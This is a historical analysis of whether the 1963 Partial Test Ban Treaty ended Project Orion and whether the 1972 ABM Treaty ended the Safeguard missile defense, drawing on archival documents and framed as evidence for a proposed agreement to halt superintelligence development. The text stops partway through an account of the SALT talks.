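# Arms control treaties as a cause of ending weapons programs

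## How a treaty can end a weapons program

An arms control treaty is an agreement in which states ban certain weapons or military activities, or limit their number or location. Some weapons programs have ended soon after a government signed such a treaty, and popular histories often name the treaty as the cause. This is hard to check, because governments also drop weapons that cost too much or perform badly. Some people now propose an international agreement to stop states from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. The record of past treaties is part of the evidence on whether such an agreement could succeed.

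### Two programs and a popular claim

Project Orion was a plan for a spaceship driven by nuclear explosions. Two weapon designers at the Los Alamos laboratory, Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett, conceived it in 1955. The ship would drop bombs behind it, roughly one a second. Each blast would turn the water or wax packed around the bomb into hot plasma, which would strike a plate at the rear and push the ship forward. The National Research Council's *Priorities in Space Science Enabled by Nuclear Power and Propulsion* (2006) gives the usual account of Orion's end. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, "essentially killing the program", and funding stopped in 1965. The report adds that even Orion's designers gave it a limited chance of success.

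Safeguard was a system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptors for shooting down ballistic missiles. President Richard Nixon announced it in March 1969 with up to twelve sites, chiefly to protect the silos of American long-range missiles. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against long-range ballistic missiles. The United States completed one Safeguard site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, declared it fully operational in the autumn of 1975 and took it out of service in February 1976. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) puts the cost at more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. Warrior Maven, a military news site, attributes the program's end to fear of a new nuclear arms race and mentions the treaty immediately afterward. The North Dakota News Cooperative's fact check, *Was North Dakota’s Nekoma Pyramid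 ballistic missile defense site shut down*, gives other reasons for the vote in Congress to close the site, including high costs and limited effectiveness.

The word "ended" covers different events here. Orion was a planned program that never entered service, and its termination in 1965 stopped its funding and work. At Grand Forks, the government deactivated a finished system.

### How an American weapons program gets its money

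Under the US Constitution, the Treasury may pay out money only after Congress has passed a law appropriating it. Congress typically grants this authority for a single fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations. The president sends a request, subcommittees in both chambers hold hearings and draft bills, and the House and Senate must then pass identical text for the president to sign. If this isn't done by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October, a stopgap law called a continuing resolution usually continues funding at about the previous year's rate.

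A separate yearly law, the National Defense Authorization Act, establishes or continues programs and gives guidance on how to use the money. It provides no budget authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the act, so Congress can authorize a program without funding it. The sums change at every stage. For fiscal year 2025, the administration requested $143.2 billion for military research, development and testing. According to Congressional Research Service figures, the House passed $146.5 billion, a Senate committee proposed $145.1 billion, and the final law gave $141.2 billion, less than any of the three.

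A program's stage affects how easily it can lose funding. When the Pentagon buys finished hardware, Congress normally approves the full cost of a usable item in one year, even if the work takes many. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on procurement explains that research money more often comes in yearly portions. A project that never leaves research, such as Orion, therefore needs new funding approved repeatedly. Even approved money may go unspent. In the 1960s, Spinardi notes, Congress typically voted funds for missile defense that the administration then did not use.

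Many supporters and opponents of weapons systems have held that a program gathers momentum once large sums are involved and becomes almost impossible to stop. If they are right, the end of a big program needs an unusual cause, and a treaty is a natural candidate. Spinardi draws on William Walker's study of British nuclear reprocessing for a different view, that large government projects depend on continuing political and organizational commitment and become hard to reverse only when contracts or international agreements make that commitment hard to break. On Walker's view, a program can end through neglect, without any mention of a treaty, if an official leaves it out of the budget request or a committee strikes it.

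### From signature to withdrawal

In American law, a treaty is an agreement that the president makes with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Treaties have made up less than 7 percent of the country's international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). The rest are executive agreements, which bind the United States without that consent. Presidents also make commitments that are not legally binding but carry political pressure to comply.

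According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), the president chooses and instructs the negotiators, whose work ends when the treaty is signed. A signed treaty is not yet binding, but a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Kritsiotis quotes this rule, from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*.

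The president next sends the treaty to the Senate. Senators can attach conditions by simple majority, but approving the treaty takes a two-thirds majority. The Versailles Treaty fell short of that in 1920, with 49 votes for and 35 against. A minority can also prolong debate until the Senate votes to close it, after which at most 30 hours remain (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Senate rarely rejects a treaty formally. More often, it leaves an unpopular one without a vote, sometimes for years.

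The president ratifies a treaty by signing a document that declares the country's consent to be bound, although writers often use "ratification" for the Senate's vote. The president may decline to sign even after the Senate has approved the treaty. A treaty between two states usually enters into force when they exchange their signed ratification documents. If carrying it out takes money, both houses of Congress must pass an ordinary law.

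A treaty can affect a weapons program well before it enters into force. The Federation of American Scientists dates the signing of the ABM Treaty to 26 May 1972, the Senate's approval to 3 August and entry into force to 3 October. According to a U.S. Army history, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird ordered a stop to construction at the second Safeguard site, in Montana, on the day of the signing. *Safeguard Montana Complex (Malmstrom AFB)*, adapted from an Army engineers' history, dates the order a day later and describes it as a suspension, with contracts permanently terminated in a further step.

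Most modern arms control treaties have a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after giving notice. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that had jeopardized the party's supreme interests, but each party judged for itself whether such events had occurred. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002 (Congressional Research Service, *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*, 2002). The Partial Test Ban Treaty has a similar clause but doesn't require a statement of reasons.

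The Constitution does not specify who may take the United States out of a treaty. Over the twentieth century, presidents came to do it alone, and courts have so far dismissed lawsuits by members of Congress who objected. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) identifies a 2023 law on the North Atlantic Treaty as apparently the first to bar a president from withdrawing from a treaty without the approval of the Senate or Congress. Under most treaties, a president who badly wants a forbidden weapon can therefore get it legally, given some months and a willing Congress. When a program banned by a treaty does not resume for decades, part of the reason may be that no president wanted it enough to withdraw.

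### Four routes from a treaty to the end of a program

A treaty can end a weapons program most directly by banning the weapon. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*.

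A treaty can instead ban a test that the weapon needs. Designers can continue drawing and calculating, but they cannot show that the weapon works, and sponsors may lose patience. According to the popular account, this is how Orion ended. It could not have flown under its own power without nuclear explosions in the air or in space.

Some treaties leave a weapon legal but cap it so low that it loses its purpose. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site, according to NTI. An agreement signed alongside the treaty allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based long-range missile launchers. Whether 100 interceptors were worth running against such a force depends on their military purpose.

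Finally, a treaty can help end a weapons program through domestic politics, even where its text permits the weapon. Signing the treaty can give the weapon's opponents a new argument, or weaken the case that the other side is racing ahead. The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* records that the signing in Moscow made Safeguard a major topic of discussion in the summer of 1972.

Each route leaves different evidence. Anyone can compare a program with the treaty article that bans or caps it. If a treaty instead deprives a program of a test or a few committee votes, the effect is recorded only in budget papers, hearings and private memoranda, if at all.

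### Testing whether the treaty was the cause

For a treaty to have caused a program's end, the treaty or the expectation of it must have come before the decision to stop. Treaties have several dates, such as signing and entry into force, and officials may act before any of them if they expect a treaty. The relevant date for the program is when officials decided to stop it, which can be long before the last contract closes. A delay between the treaty and that decision also needs explaining. Orion's funding ended two years after the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed, which left time for other causes to contribute.

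It also matters whether the people who controlled the program's funding cited the treaty when they decided to end it. There may be several such people. Congress, for example, voted to end the Safeguard missile deployment after the Secretary of Defense had recommended scaling back operations, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977). What these people said at the time is stronger evidence than what engineers or journalists wrote later, but it isn't conclusive, because a treaty gives an official a respectable reason to drop a project that has failed. The treaty may also have mattered even if no one mentioned it, since officials seldom ask for money for something that everyone knows is illegal.

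The effect of a treaty on a weapons program depends on a counterfactual, namely whether and when the program would have ended without the treaty. The timing matters as much as whether it would have ended at all. Suppose a program stops in its tenth year. The treaty shortened the program by one year if it would otherwise have run out of money in its eleventh, but by twenty if it would have run to its thirtieth. Nobody can observe those missing years, so they have to be estimated from the program's budget before the treaty, the number and strength of its sponsors, its technical results and what happened to similar programs.

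Another test, possible only after a treaty lapses, is whether the weapons program returns. If the treaty was all that held the program back, the program's supporters should revive it once they are free to. But a revival may have another cause, such as a new enemy. A failure to return is also weak evidence that the treaty wasn't the cause, because after thirty years the teams have scattered and the technology is out of date.

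Reverse causation, in which a program's weakness leads the government to sign the treaty, is easy to overlook. A government whose missile defense works poorly gives up little by agreeing to limit missile defenses, and it gets a limit on the other side's in return. Officials may later sincerely cite the treaty as the reason the program ended, although the program was already failing. The only way to detect this is to ask whether the program would have ended without the treaty. The U.S. Army history says that the ABM Treaty in many respects "validated the status quo", since it allowed one site near a capital, where the Soviet Union had its system, and one near missile silos, where the United States was building. But the same history describes thousands of construction workers in Montana suddenly without work, so the treaty must have done more than record existing plans.

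It is a mistake to overlook the selection effect, the tendency of states to join treaties that require what they would have done anyway. A count showing that parties to a treaty seldom build the banned weapon may reflect only which states were willing to sign. Selection also affects what treaties contain. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations observes that the need for a two-thirds vote may influence a treaty's content before the Senate receives it. A draft that would eliminate a popular weapon is less likely to get that far, so existing treaties are a biased sample of those that negotiators could have written.

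### What each kind of evidence can show

Archives are best for showing who decided, in what order and for what stated reasons. They also show when officials said one thing in public and another in private. In April 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sent a colleague a list of scientists who, according to the list, would "probably favor the ABM". Spinardi found that the list's title described their views as unbiased. But files can be secret or lost, and even a complete set records only what people thought would happen without a treaty.

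Programs that ended without a treaty can help show whether a treaty caused another program to end. NERVA, an American rocket engine heated by a nuclear reactor, needed no nuclear explosions, and its backers never found a mission for it after the Apollo moon landings. The National Research Council reports that the government had canceled it by 1972. Such cases indicate how often ambitious programs end without a treaty. But no two programs are alike, and a writer can pick the cases that suit the argument.

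Formal models use mathematics to work out what states would do given certain aims and information. They can show that an argument is logically consistent, for example that a cap is stable only if each side can detect cheating in time, but not that real governments had those aims. Statistical studies estimate an average effect across many states or treaties, and the better ones try to correct for selection. But an average is weak evidence about a single program, and there are few arms control cases to count.

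The main sources on a possible halt to AI development are draft agreements. They show what states would have to promise and whether anyone has worked out how states would check that the others keep their promises, but no government has yet had to give up anything under them.

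## Project Orion and the 1963 test ban: the documentary record

The United States spent about $10 million on Project Orion over seven years and never built a ship, according to *Death of a Project* (1965), an article in *Science* by Freeman Dyson, a physicist who had worked on the design. Dyson is the best-known witness to Orion's end, but he had a stake in the project, so his account needs checking against Air Force papers, diplomatic telegrams and his son George's later history.

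### How the ship was to work

A rocket gains speed by throwing material backward. The faster the material leaves, the less of it the rocket has to carry. In the standard equation, the starting mass divided by the final mass equals e^(Δv/V), where Δv is the total change in speed the mission needs, V is the speed of the exhaust and e is about 2.718. Dyson put the upper limit of V at about 4 kilometers per second for chemical rockets and 8 for rockets heated by a nuclear reactor, because the temperature of the burning fuel or of the engine's solid parts restricts the exhaust speed. For a mission with a Δv of 24 kilometers per second, a chemical rocket would have to start at about 400 times its final mass, and a reactor-heated one at about 20 times.

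Orion's designers avoided the temperature limit by releasing the energy outside the ship. General Atomic, the San Diego company that ran the project, described the cycle to the Air Force in Day and Nance's *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion (Orion) Technical Status Summary and Ground-Oriented Development Plan* (1965). Each bomb explodes roughly 80 feet from a steel plate called the pusher. The plasma reaches about 120,000 kelvin when it hits the plate, but contact lasts only about a ten-thousandth of a second, too briefly for the heat to sink in. A film of oil a few thousandths of an inch thick protects the steel. Shock absorbers between the plate and the crew reduce the acceleration from about 10,000 times that of gravity to less than 10 times. The plate returns to its resting position before the next blast.

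The early designs were for ships of thousands of tons. By 1964 the team had settled on a smaller engine with a plate 10 meters across, light enough for a Saturn V moon rocket to lift into orbit. It would have had an effective exhaust speed of roughly 18 to 25 kilometers per second. A ship with this engine would start the mission above at only three or four times its final mass. Dyson wrote that ships of this class could take eight people and 100 tons of payload to Mars and back, and that the Saturn rockets would account for more than half the cost.

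The team tested parts of the design. Early in the project, it flew a model weighing about 300 pounds to a height of about 200 feet on five TNT charges, to show that a craft pushed by separate blasts could stay stable. (Flora's historical essay *Project Orion* (1993) describes a flight of 100 meters on six charges in November 1959.) Engineers later fired sheets of high explosive at scaled-down plates and shock absorbers, at the pressures expected in the full-sized engine. Physicists compared their calculations of how the bomb's debris would spread with data from a high-altitude nuclear test in 1962, and the two agreed well.

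Nobody exploded an Orion bomb or exposed a pusher plate to a nuclear blast. These were still the first two milestones in Day and Nance's plan of May 1965. Dyson considered the project's results "a rather firm technical basis" for believing that such ships could fly, and wrote that nobody had seriously challenged the technical findings. But officials at NASA and the Defense Department had raised technical doubts in letters that Dyson's article does not discuss.

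### A space project with a military sponsor

When the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) became Orion's first sponsor in 1958, it let the team name peaceful exploration of the planets as the main goal. NASA then took over civilian space work, and ARPA dropped the project in 1960. Theodore Taylor, the former bomb designer who led Orion, had to turn to the Air Force, which by law could fund only projects that met a direct military requirement. According to Dyson, Orion was from then until 1965 a military project in name, although the technical work stayed the same.

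Some officers enthusiastically supplied the requirement. In *Project Orion*, a Make article adapted from his book, George Dyson quotes a plan by Captain Donald Mixson for about 20 ships stationed in deep space, each with nuclear weapons and a crew of 20 to 30. An enemy would need a day or more to reach the ships, so they could survive a surprise attack on the United States. The ships would need about ten hours to carry out a strike, which Mixson presented as evidence that the fleet was useful only for retaliation.

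In January 1961, General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles of the Strategic Air Command, signed a formal requirement for an armed base in orbit that would use Orion's engine. The Space Review's *Starfleet was closer than you think* cites this and other declassified memoranda. The essay laments the loss of the ship, but its notes identify the documents. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, shared Power's view and in 1962 proposed spending $1.36 billion on the base and the engine together over fiscal years 1963 to 1967. This was about $270 million a year, at a time when Orion was receiving between $1 million and $2 million a year.

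Dyson called the military applications "either spurious or positively undesirable". Taylor later remembered devising "crazy doomsday machines", including bombs buried in the Moon to throw rocks at the Soviet Union, because the team thought the project needed them to survive. Flora adds that bombs in orbit had little use because both superpowers were deploying missiles that could reach their targets in fifteen minutes. The physicists, then, treated the weapon mainly as a way to get money. Power and LeMay's interest in it is harder to dismiss, since they asked for a fifth of the Air Force's space development budget. Orion was a planned weapons program in that its military sponsors wanted a weapon, although most of its designers wanted to go to Mars.

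### Article I and the exception that negotiators dropped

Article I of the Partial Test Ban Treaty commits each party to refrain from "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" under water, in the air or beyond the atmosphere, "including outer space", at any place under its jurisdiction or control (text published by Teaching American History). The article's second paragraph also forbids a party to take part in such an explosion "anywhere" in those environments (National Archives text), so the ban covers even a ship near Saturn, which is arguably outside every country's jurisdiction.

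The treaty's ban on "any other nuclear explosion" made Orion's flight illegal for both military and exploratory missions. Acting Secretary of State George Ball told President Kennedy that the phrase covered peaceful explosions. The historical summary *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* quotes his explanation that, without additional controls, nobody could easily tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test.

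The United States had originally sought an exception for peaceful explosions. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, insisted on taking an American draft of August 1962 to Moscow, according to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. The draft that the Americans and British put forward there had a separate article on such explosions. One clause would have allowed them if all the original parties agreed. Another contained a more complicated formula, which the negotiators had not yet presented.

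Harriman's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* records that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, objected on 17 July 1963 to an exception for peaceful explosions. Gromyko said that the treaty already had one large gap, because it left underground explosions legal, and that another would lower its value in the eyes of the public. Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator, answered that the Soviet Union had nothing to fear because the unanimity clause would give it a veto. He also pointed out that the Soviet draft banned only weapons tests and so would have permitted peaceful explosions. Harriman offered to consider giving up the complicated formula if Gromyko would accept the unanimity clause. Gromyko replied that the Soviet objection had nothing to do with the power to refuse consent, and that each country could still decide for itself about peaceful explosions underground. Hailsham doubted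 that this was enough, since large engineering projects would release gas and debris to the surface.

Harriman cared more about a withdrawal clause, which the Americans wanted chiefly in case China began testing. He thought that the Senate might refuse the treaty without one. Gromyko also opposed that clause, but Harriman reported in a second message, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, that by the end of the day Gromyko seemed ready to accept it if the Americans dropped the exception for peaceful explosions. Washington had already approved such a trade on 16 July, on the understanding that an amendment might restore peaceful uses later. It had also instructed Harriman to make clear, if the exception was dropped, that the ban in Article I included peaceful explosions.

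So the American government knew that it was giving up peaceful explosions in space, and it received something it wanted in return. Little evidence suggests that Orion's future affected the decision. Neither telegram mentions the project, and the negotiators' examples were economic development and engineering works. The lost exception would also have helped Orion little, because its unanimity clause would have required Soviet permission for an American ship to explode its bombs, and the project's Air Force sponsors were proposing to arm that ship against the Soviet Union. Amending the treaty would have been no easier, because Gromyko and Harriman had agreed that amendments would need the consent of all three original parties.

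### What engineers could still have tested

The treaty allowed underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond the country's borders, and it soon made such tests routine, according to the National Security Archive. Much of the remaining work on Orion could still be done below ground or with ordinary explosives. Day and Nance set out a four-phase plan in which only the last phase needed nuclear explosions in space.

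The team would begin with small underground nuclear tests, using a bomb in a vacuum chamber to drive plasma against a plate and measure how much of the surface burned away. Early tests of the full-sized bomb unit would also take place underground. In the next phase, engineers would build a complete prototype engine and fire about 100 production bombs in deep shafts to check that each gave the same yield.

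Engineers would test the engine with chemical explosives. They would mount it upside down on a test stand and strike the plate with blasts from sheets of explosive once a second, up to 100 times in a run. Foam or similar material between the explosive and the plate would shape the push to match that of a nuclear blast. Day and Nance argued that this was a fair test because the oil film and the bomb's own packing kept heat and radiation away from the rest of the engine, so the shock absorbers would respond only to the push. A third phase would repeat these trials on engines built for flight.

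The project would not need to break the treaty until it tested an engine in space. A chemical rocket would carry an unmanned engine above 120 kilometers, where it would fire a series of bombs. The engine would then come down in the sea, and engineers would inspect it. Crews would later test complete ships in orbit. Day and Nance estimated that the orbital program would take 14 Saturn V launches and several thousand bombs.

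The plan has weaknesses as evidence. The people who wrote it wanted the project to continue, it contains no dates or costs, and it appeared after NASA had refused to pay. It also assumes that the blast simulation would work at full size, which the team had tested only on smaller pieces. Still, it shows that the next steps in 1963 and 1964 were legal. The first milestone was a small underground test of a plate, which the treaty allowed but the team lacked the money to carry out.

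A sponsor deciding whether to fund the first three phases would also consider the last one, because an agency gains little from a finished engine it may not switch on. The treaty could therefore discourage funding years before any illegal test was due. How much it did so depends on what the sponsors were willing to spend before 1963.

### Refusals before the treaty and work after it

NASA turned Orion down in February 1960. Richard Horner, a senior NASA official, wrote to ARPA that the engine "appears to suffer from such major research and development problems" that it would not compete successfully for support. *Project Orion*, Kantrowitz's 2002 review of George Dyson's book, quotes another of NASA's reasons, that it would be "extremely difficult to divert funds from nearer-term projects". NASA refused again in September 1961, according to Orion Drive's *History of Project Orion*, an enthusiast's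 chronology that cites no document for the date.

The Defense Department was also unwilling to invest heavily in Orion. According to The Space Review, Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert approved LeMay's space plan in 1962 but did not ask the department for the money because he knew Defense Secretary Robert McNamara would not support it. Power protested in a letter of 3 November to Harold Brown, McNamara's director of research and engineering. Brown answered on 15 November that development would be risky and that, even if the military came to need heavy ships in space, it was "far from clear that substantial investment in ORION is warranted now". Dyson describes similar refusals each year. McNamara's office told the Air Force to find a partner in NASA if it wanted Orion for nonmilitary reasons.

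Brown's stated grounds for rejecting a large increase were risk and lack of need, the same terms the department used for other expensive aircraft and spacecraft. He might still have had a coming test ban in mind, since an American draft had existed since August. By the end of 1962, both agencies that could have paid for a ship had declined, and neither had cited a treaty in the letters quoted here.

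Then Orion's prospects improved slightly. NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight was starting to worry about what it would do after the Apollo moon landings. According to Orion Drive, General Atomic won a small NASA study contract in July 1963, the same month Harriman was in Moscow. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. The Senate approved it 80 to 19 on 24 September (FAS, *Senate Approves Test Ban*, 1963), and it entered into force on 10 October.

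Work on Orion continued for more than a year after the treaty. General Atomic finished a summary of its NASA study in January 1964 and a multivolume report that September, according to the document list in *1958-1965 Project Orion*. During 1964 the Air Force-funded team tested plates and shock absorbers with repeated blasts, and late in the year it completed improved engine designs. Wernher von Braun, who directed the NASA center developing the Saturn rockets, wrote a report in favor of the idea. In October James Nance, by then project director, persuaded the government to declassify the basic facts so that supporters could finally argue for Orion in public. Flora calls the treaty a "hammer blow" but notes that an exemption for peaceful programs still seemed possible.

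The Air Force tired of paying for a project that McNamara would not let grow, and it said it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution. NASA decided against contributing in December 1964 and announced the decision in January 1965. That month Lieutenant Colonel John Burke of the Air Force wrote that the Defense Department considered the concept technically sound, but that "without NASA support the DOD and Air Force will not continue the program". He set April as the end of technical work. General Atomic stopped its research in February and spent the remaining months on records and a final report. The Air Force formally ended the project on 30 June 1965.

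Orion Drive quotes a statement by Burke that is the closest thing to an official explanation for the project's end, and it links that end to NASA's funding. Burke, an officer who favored the project, had good reason to mention a legal obstacle if he thought it decisive, although he may have considered the treaty too obvious to mention.

### Dyson's inquest and his later testimony

Dyson wrote his *Science* article as an inquest into Orion and held four groups responsible for its end. The Defense Department saw Orion as another Air Force extravagance, like the nuclear-powered airplane on which it had already wasted large sums. NASA's leaders needed to keep the space program popular, and any official who thought about Orion would picture a shipload of bombs "wiping out half of Florida", however easily engineers could prevent such an accident. Most scientists considered propulsion a job for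 engineers and wanted the money for instruments. A researcher who had just lost a telescope to budget limits would not welcome a new engine costing billions.

The remaining group in Dyson's account was the promoters of the test ban, in the State Department, Congress, the White House and the President's Science Advisory Committee. Most had never heard of Orion. Some of the science advisers had, but they knew it as an Air Force plan for military operations in space, and they were trying to keep the arms race from spreading to new places. Dyson wrote that they "felt no qualms in crushing it". He thought all four groups had acted from good motives and was surprised that Orion had survived for seven years.

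Dyson says little in this article about the treaty's legal effect, only that after the signing nuclear explosions became "more than ever politically questionable". He also leaves out that, by his own later account, he belonged to one of the groups he accuses. In *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1998, he recalled spending the summers of 1962 and 1963 at the government's Disarmament Agency, where he argued for the ban.

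In the interview, he said he changed his mind after plotting the number of nuclear tests per year since 1945 and finding that it doubled about every three years. He explained that a test took about three years to prepare, and each one raised two new questions that needed two more tests. He concluded that only a ban would stop the growth, and he supported one even though it "meant saying goodbye to Orion". He told Retro Report that he had testified in the Senate for a treaty that "meant death to Orion". The FAS newsletter confirms that he appeared before the Foreign Relations Committee for the Federation of American Scientists. According to the newsletter, he and a colleague discussed missile defense and the treaty's importance for influencing Soviet policy.

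These recollections are good evidence that Dyson, a leading member of the team, believed in 1963 that the treaty would end Orion. They are weaker evidence about why the money stopped, since he did not control it. They also date from more than thirty years later and simplify his 1965 account, in which he blamed the treaty's supporters and three other groups.

Fallout gave Dyson another reason to give up on the ship. He calculated that fallout from a mission would cause about one extra cancer in the world, and according to Kantrowitz he had lost his enthusiasm by 1959. Bernstein, a physicist who worked on the project in 1958 and 1959, also reports Dyson's doubts about fallout in *Reflections on Project Orion* (2020). His explanation of the project's end, which does not mention the treaty, is that nobody really wanted to pay for Orion and the money ran out in February 1965.

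### Did the treaty end Orion?

Nobody disputes that Orion could not fly without breaking the treaty, and the argument that the treaty ended the project starts there. An agency that wanted to avoid controversy had a strong reason not to adopt a project that would require either an amendment acceptable to Moscow or American withdrawal from a popular treaty. NASA's decision came sixteen months after the signing, and Dyson reports that its leaders then wanted political stability above all. The treaty quite possibly tipped the decision.

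This argument is weakened by Orion's troubles before the treaty was signed. NASA had already refused the project twice, and the Defense Department had rejected any expansion. Flora cites a 1964 estimate of $1.5 billion for the project, about 150 times what the government spent on it in seven years. If the treaty had been the main cause of Orion's end, one would also expect a break in funding afterward, but NASA's small contract continued, the Air Force kept paying, and the team kept designing ships that it could not legally fly. The documents fit better with the view that the treaty removed one of the last hopes of a project that was already badly underfunded.

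Even that may overstate the treaty's separate role, because the treaty and Orion's end shared some causes. The treaty's preamble gives radioactive contamination of the environment as a reason for the ban. Fear of fallout also made Orion hard to defend, and Dyson said in 1998 that he had come to expect failure largely because of it. Some of the same officials also took part in both debates. McNamara and Brown, who had refused to expand Orion, testified for the treaty in 1963. Power and LeMay, Orion's military patrons, were among the few people quoted in a Senate subcommittee report that stressed the treaty's military disadvantages. If Power and LeMay had won the argument, the government might have funded Orion and rejected the treaty.

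Without the treaty, Orion would still have needed NASA's approval in December 1964. Fear of a launch accident and Apollo's claim on the budget would have been the same. If NASA had agreed, the project might have reached its first underground tests and lasted a few more years. It would then have faced the problem that ended the NERVA nuclear rocket, which was legal to fly but had no mission after the moon landings. The treaty probably shortened Orion's life by a few years at most, and perhaps not at all.

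The treaty did make Orion's end harder to reverse. A later president who wanted the ship would have had to amend the treaty or withdraw from it, which takes three months' notice. No president has tried, and Dyson came to think there would be no point. In a foreword written in 2012, which Bernstein published, he wrote that the political and environmental objections of 1965 were probably permanent. He also thought that small unmanned spacecraft could now do the work for which Orion would have carried a thousand tons, so even a version without fallout would have no suitable mission.

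## Safeguard and the ABM Treaty: the documentary record

Safeguard had the backing that Orion lacked. President Nixon lobbied for it personally, the government spent $5.7 billion on it between 1969 and 1976, and the Army finished a working site near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The program ended in two steps, which popular accounts tend to merge. The ABM Treaty stopped work on the other sites that the Army was building or planning in 1972. Three and a half years later, Congress voted to close Grand Forks, although the treaty permitted that site.

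### Two radars and two interceptors

Soviet missiles would come over the Arctic, where the Perimeter Acquisition Radar would detect them at long range. This radar filled a concrete building 128 feet high. It steered its beam electronically instead of turning an antenna, so it could follow many objects at once. It passed their paths to the Missile Site Radar, a concrete pyramid with an antenna on each of its four faces. This second radar tracked the warheads and guided interceptors toward them.

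The U.S. Army's history of the site describes two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan, a three-stage missile, was to destroy incoming warheads above the atmosphere, at heights of up to about 100 miles, where light decoys travel alongside the warheads and are hard to tell from them. Sprint, a smaller and much faster missile, was to intercept warheads inside the atmosphere, where air resistance strips the decoys away. Its range was too short to protect more than a small area. Grand Forks had 30 Spartans and 70 Sprints.

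Safeguard's design came from Sentinel, which President Lyndon Johnson's government announced in 1967 to protect cities from a small Chinese attack. One Missile Site Radar at each site was reasonable for that purpose. Nixon's version had to protect missile silos from the Soviet Union, which could send enough warheads to attack the radar first. The Army asked for two radars at every site, but the government refused. *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Baucom, 1989) describes one feared attack, in which relatively light Soviet warheads would destroy the radars, leaving the interceptors without guidance, and heavier ones would then destroy the silos.

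### Twelve sites and a tied vote

Sentinel's sites were mostly near big cities, and residents objected to living beside nuclear interceptors. Critics called the bases "megaton magnets" because the Soviet Union would aim at them. The new administration halted Sentinel in February 1969 and announced Safeguard on 14 March. Four of Safeguard's twelve sites would defend fields of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force. Most of the other eight would have only Spartan interceptors, to cover the whole country thinly. The full plan called for about 900 interceptors and 19 radars.

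Safeguard's supporters disagreed about its purpose. Kissinger told Nixon in a memorandum that March that one group wanted to protect the missiles and thought any serious defense of cities would start a costly arms race. The other group hoped Safeguard would be the first step toward defending cities against the Soviet Union. Spinardi, who found the memorandum in Nixon's files, thinks these divisions and the technical doubts make the program's approval more puzzling than its cancellation.

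On 10 March Nixon's adviser Bryce Harlow estimated that the Senate would reject even a modified system by 58 votes to 42. Nixon then telephoned and met senators, concentrating on the undecided. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew's casting vote saved the system. A broader amendment that would also have forbidden research on Safeguard lost the same day by 89 to 11, according to the congressional vote database Voteview (*91st Congress > Senate > Vote 53*, 1969). Most of the opponents therefore objected to deploying Safeguard but not to continuing research on it.

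The tie was the high point of the opposition. A year later the Senate voted 62 to 33 against removing the money for the first two sites, at Grand Forks and at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana (Voteview, *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 482*, 1970). The administration also won approval for work at two more Minuteman fields, Whiteman in Missouri and Warren in Wyoming, but the Senate would not accept the sites meant to protect the population. By 1971, therefore, Congress had cut the plan from twelve sites to about four, before the Soviet Union had agreed to anything.

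### Doubts inside the government

The Defense Department reviewed the program at the end of 1969. It calculated that with four sites and a total of 384 interceptors, 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack on their fields by 1,000 to 1,400 Soviet warheads, but about 2,000 warheads would overwhelm the defense. The review recommended developing smaller, cheaper radars and a better Sprint. A member of Kissinger's staff read this as an admission that Safeguard's parts were poorly suited to the job.

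The Army expected even less. In January 1970 Kissinger reported to Nixon an Army analysis which found that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out Soviet attack. This number isn't directly comparable with the department's, which counted all surviving missiles under a larger defense. It is still striking evidence, because the Army had pressed for missile defense for a decade and would run the system. But the agency that produced such estimates wanted money for a replacement designed specifically to defend silos, so it had a reason to be pessimistic about Safeguard.

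Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, had less to gain from criticizing its own product. In April 1970 it told the administration that the system would meet its specifications but that "its contribution to military missions will be very slight". Bell also wanted to leave the missile defense business when the work was done. Safeguard passed its tests, but few insiders expected it to work in a war. The tests measured radars, missiles and software against a specification inherited largely from Sentinel, and most experts thought that specification did not represent a large nuclear attack.

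These defects were documented more than two years before the treaty, so Congress did not need to find a new one when it later closed Grand Forks as ineffective.

### From four sites to two

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In April 1970 the Americans offered to limit each side to one ABM site, around its capital. The Soviet Union, which already had a system around Moscow, promptly accepted. But the United States was building at missile fields in North Dakota and Montana and had no money for a site at Washington. Kissinger later called the offer a "first-class blunder". In August the Americans also proposed a complete ban, without withdrawing the first offer.

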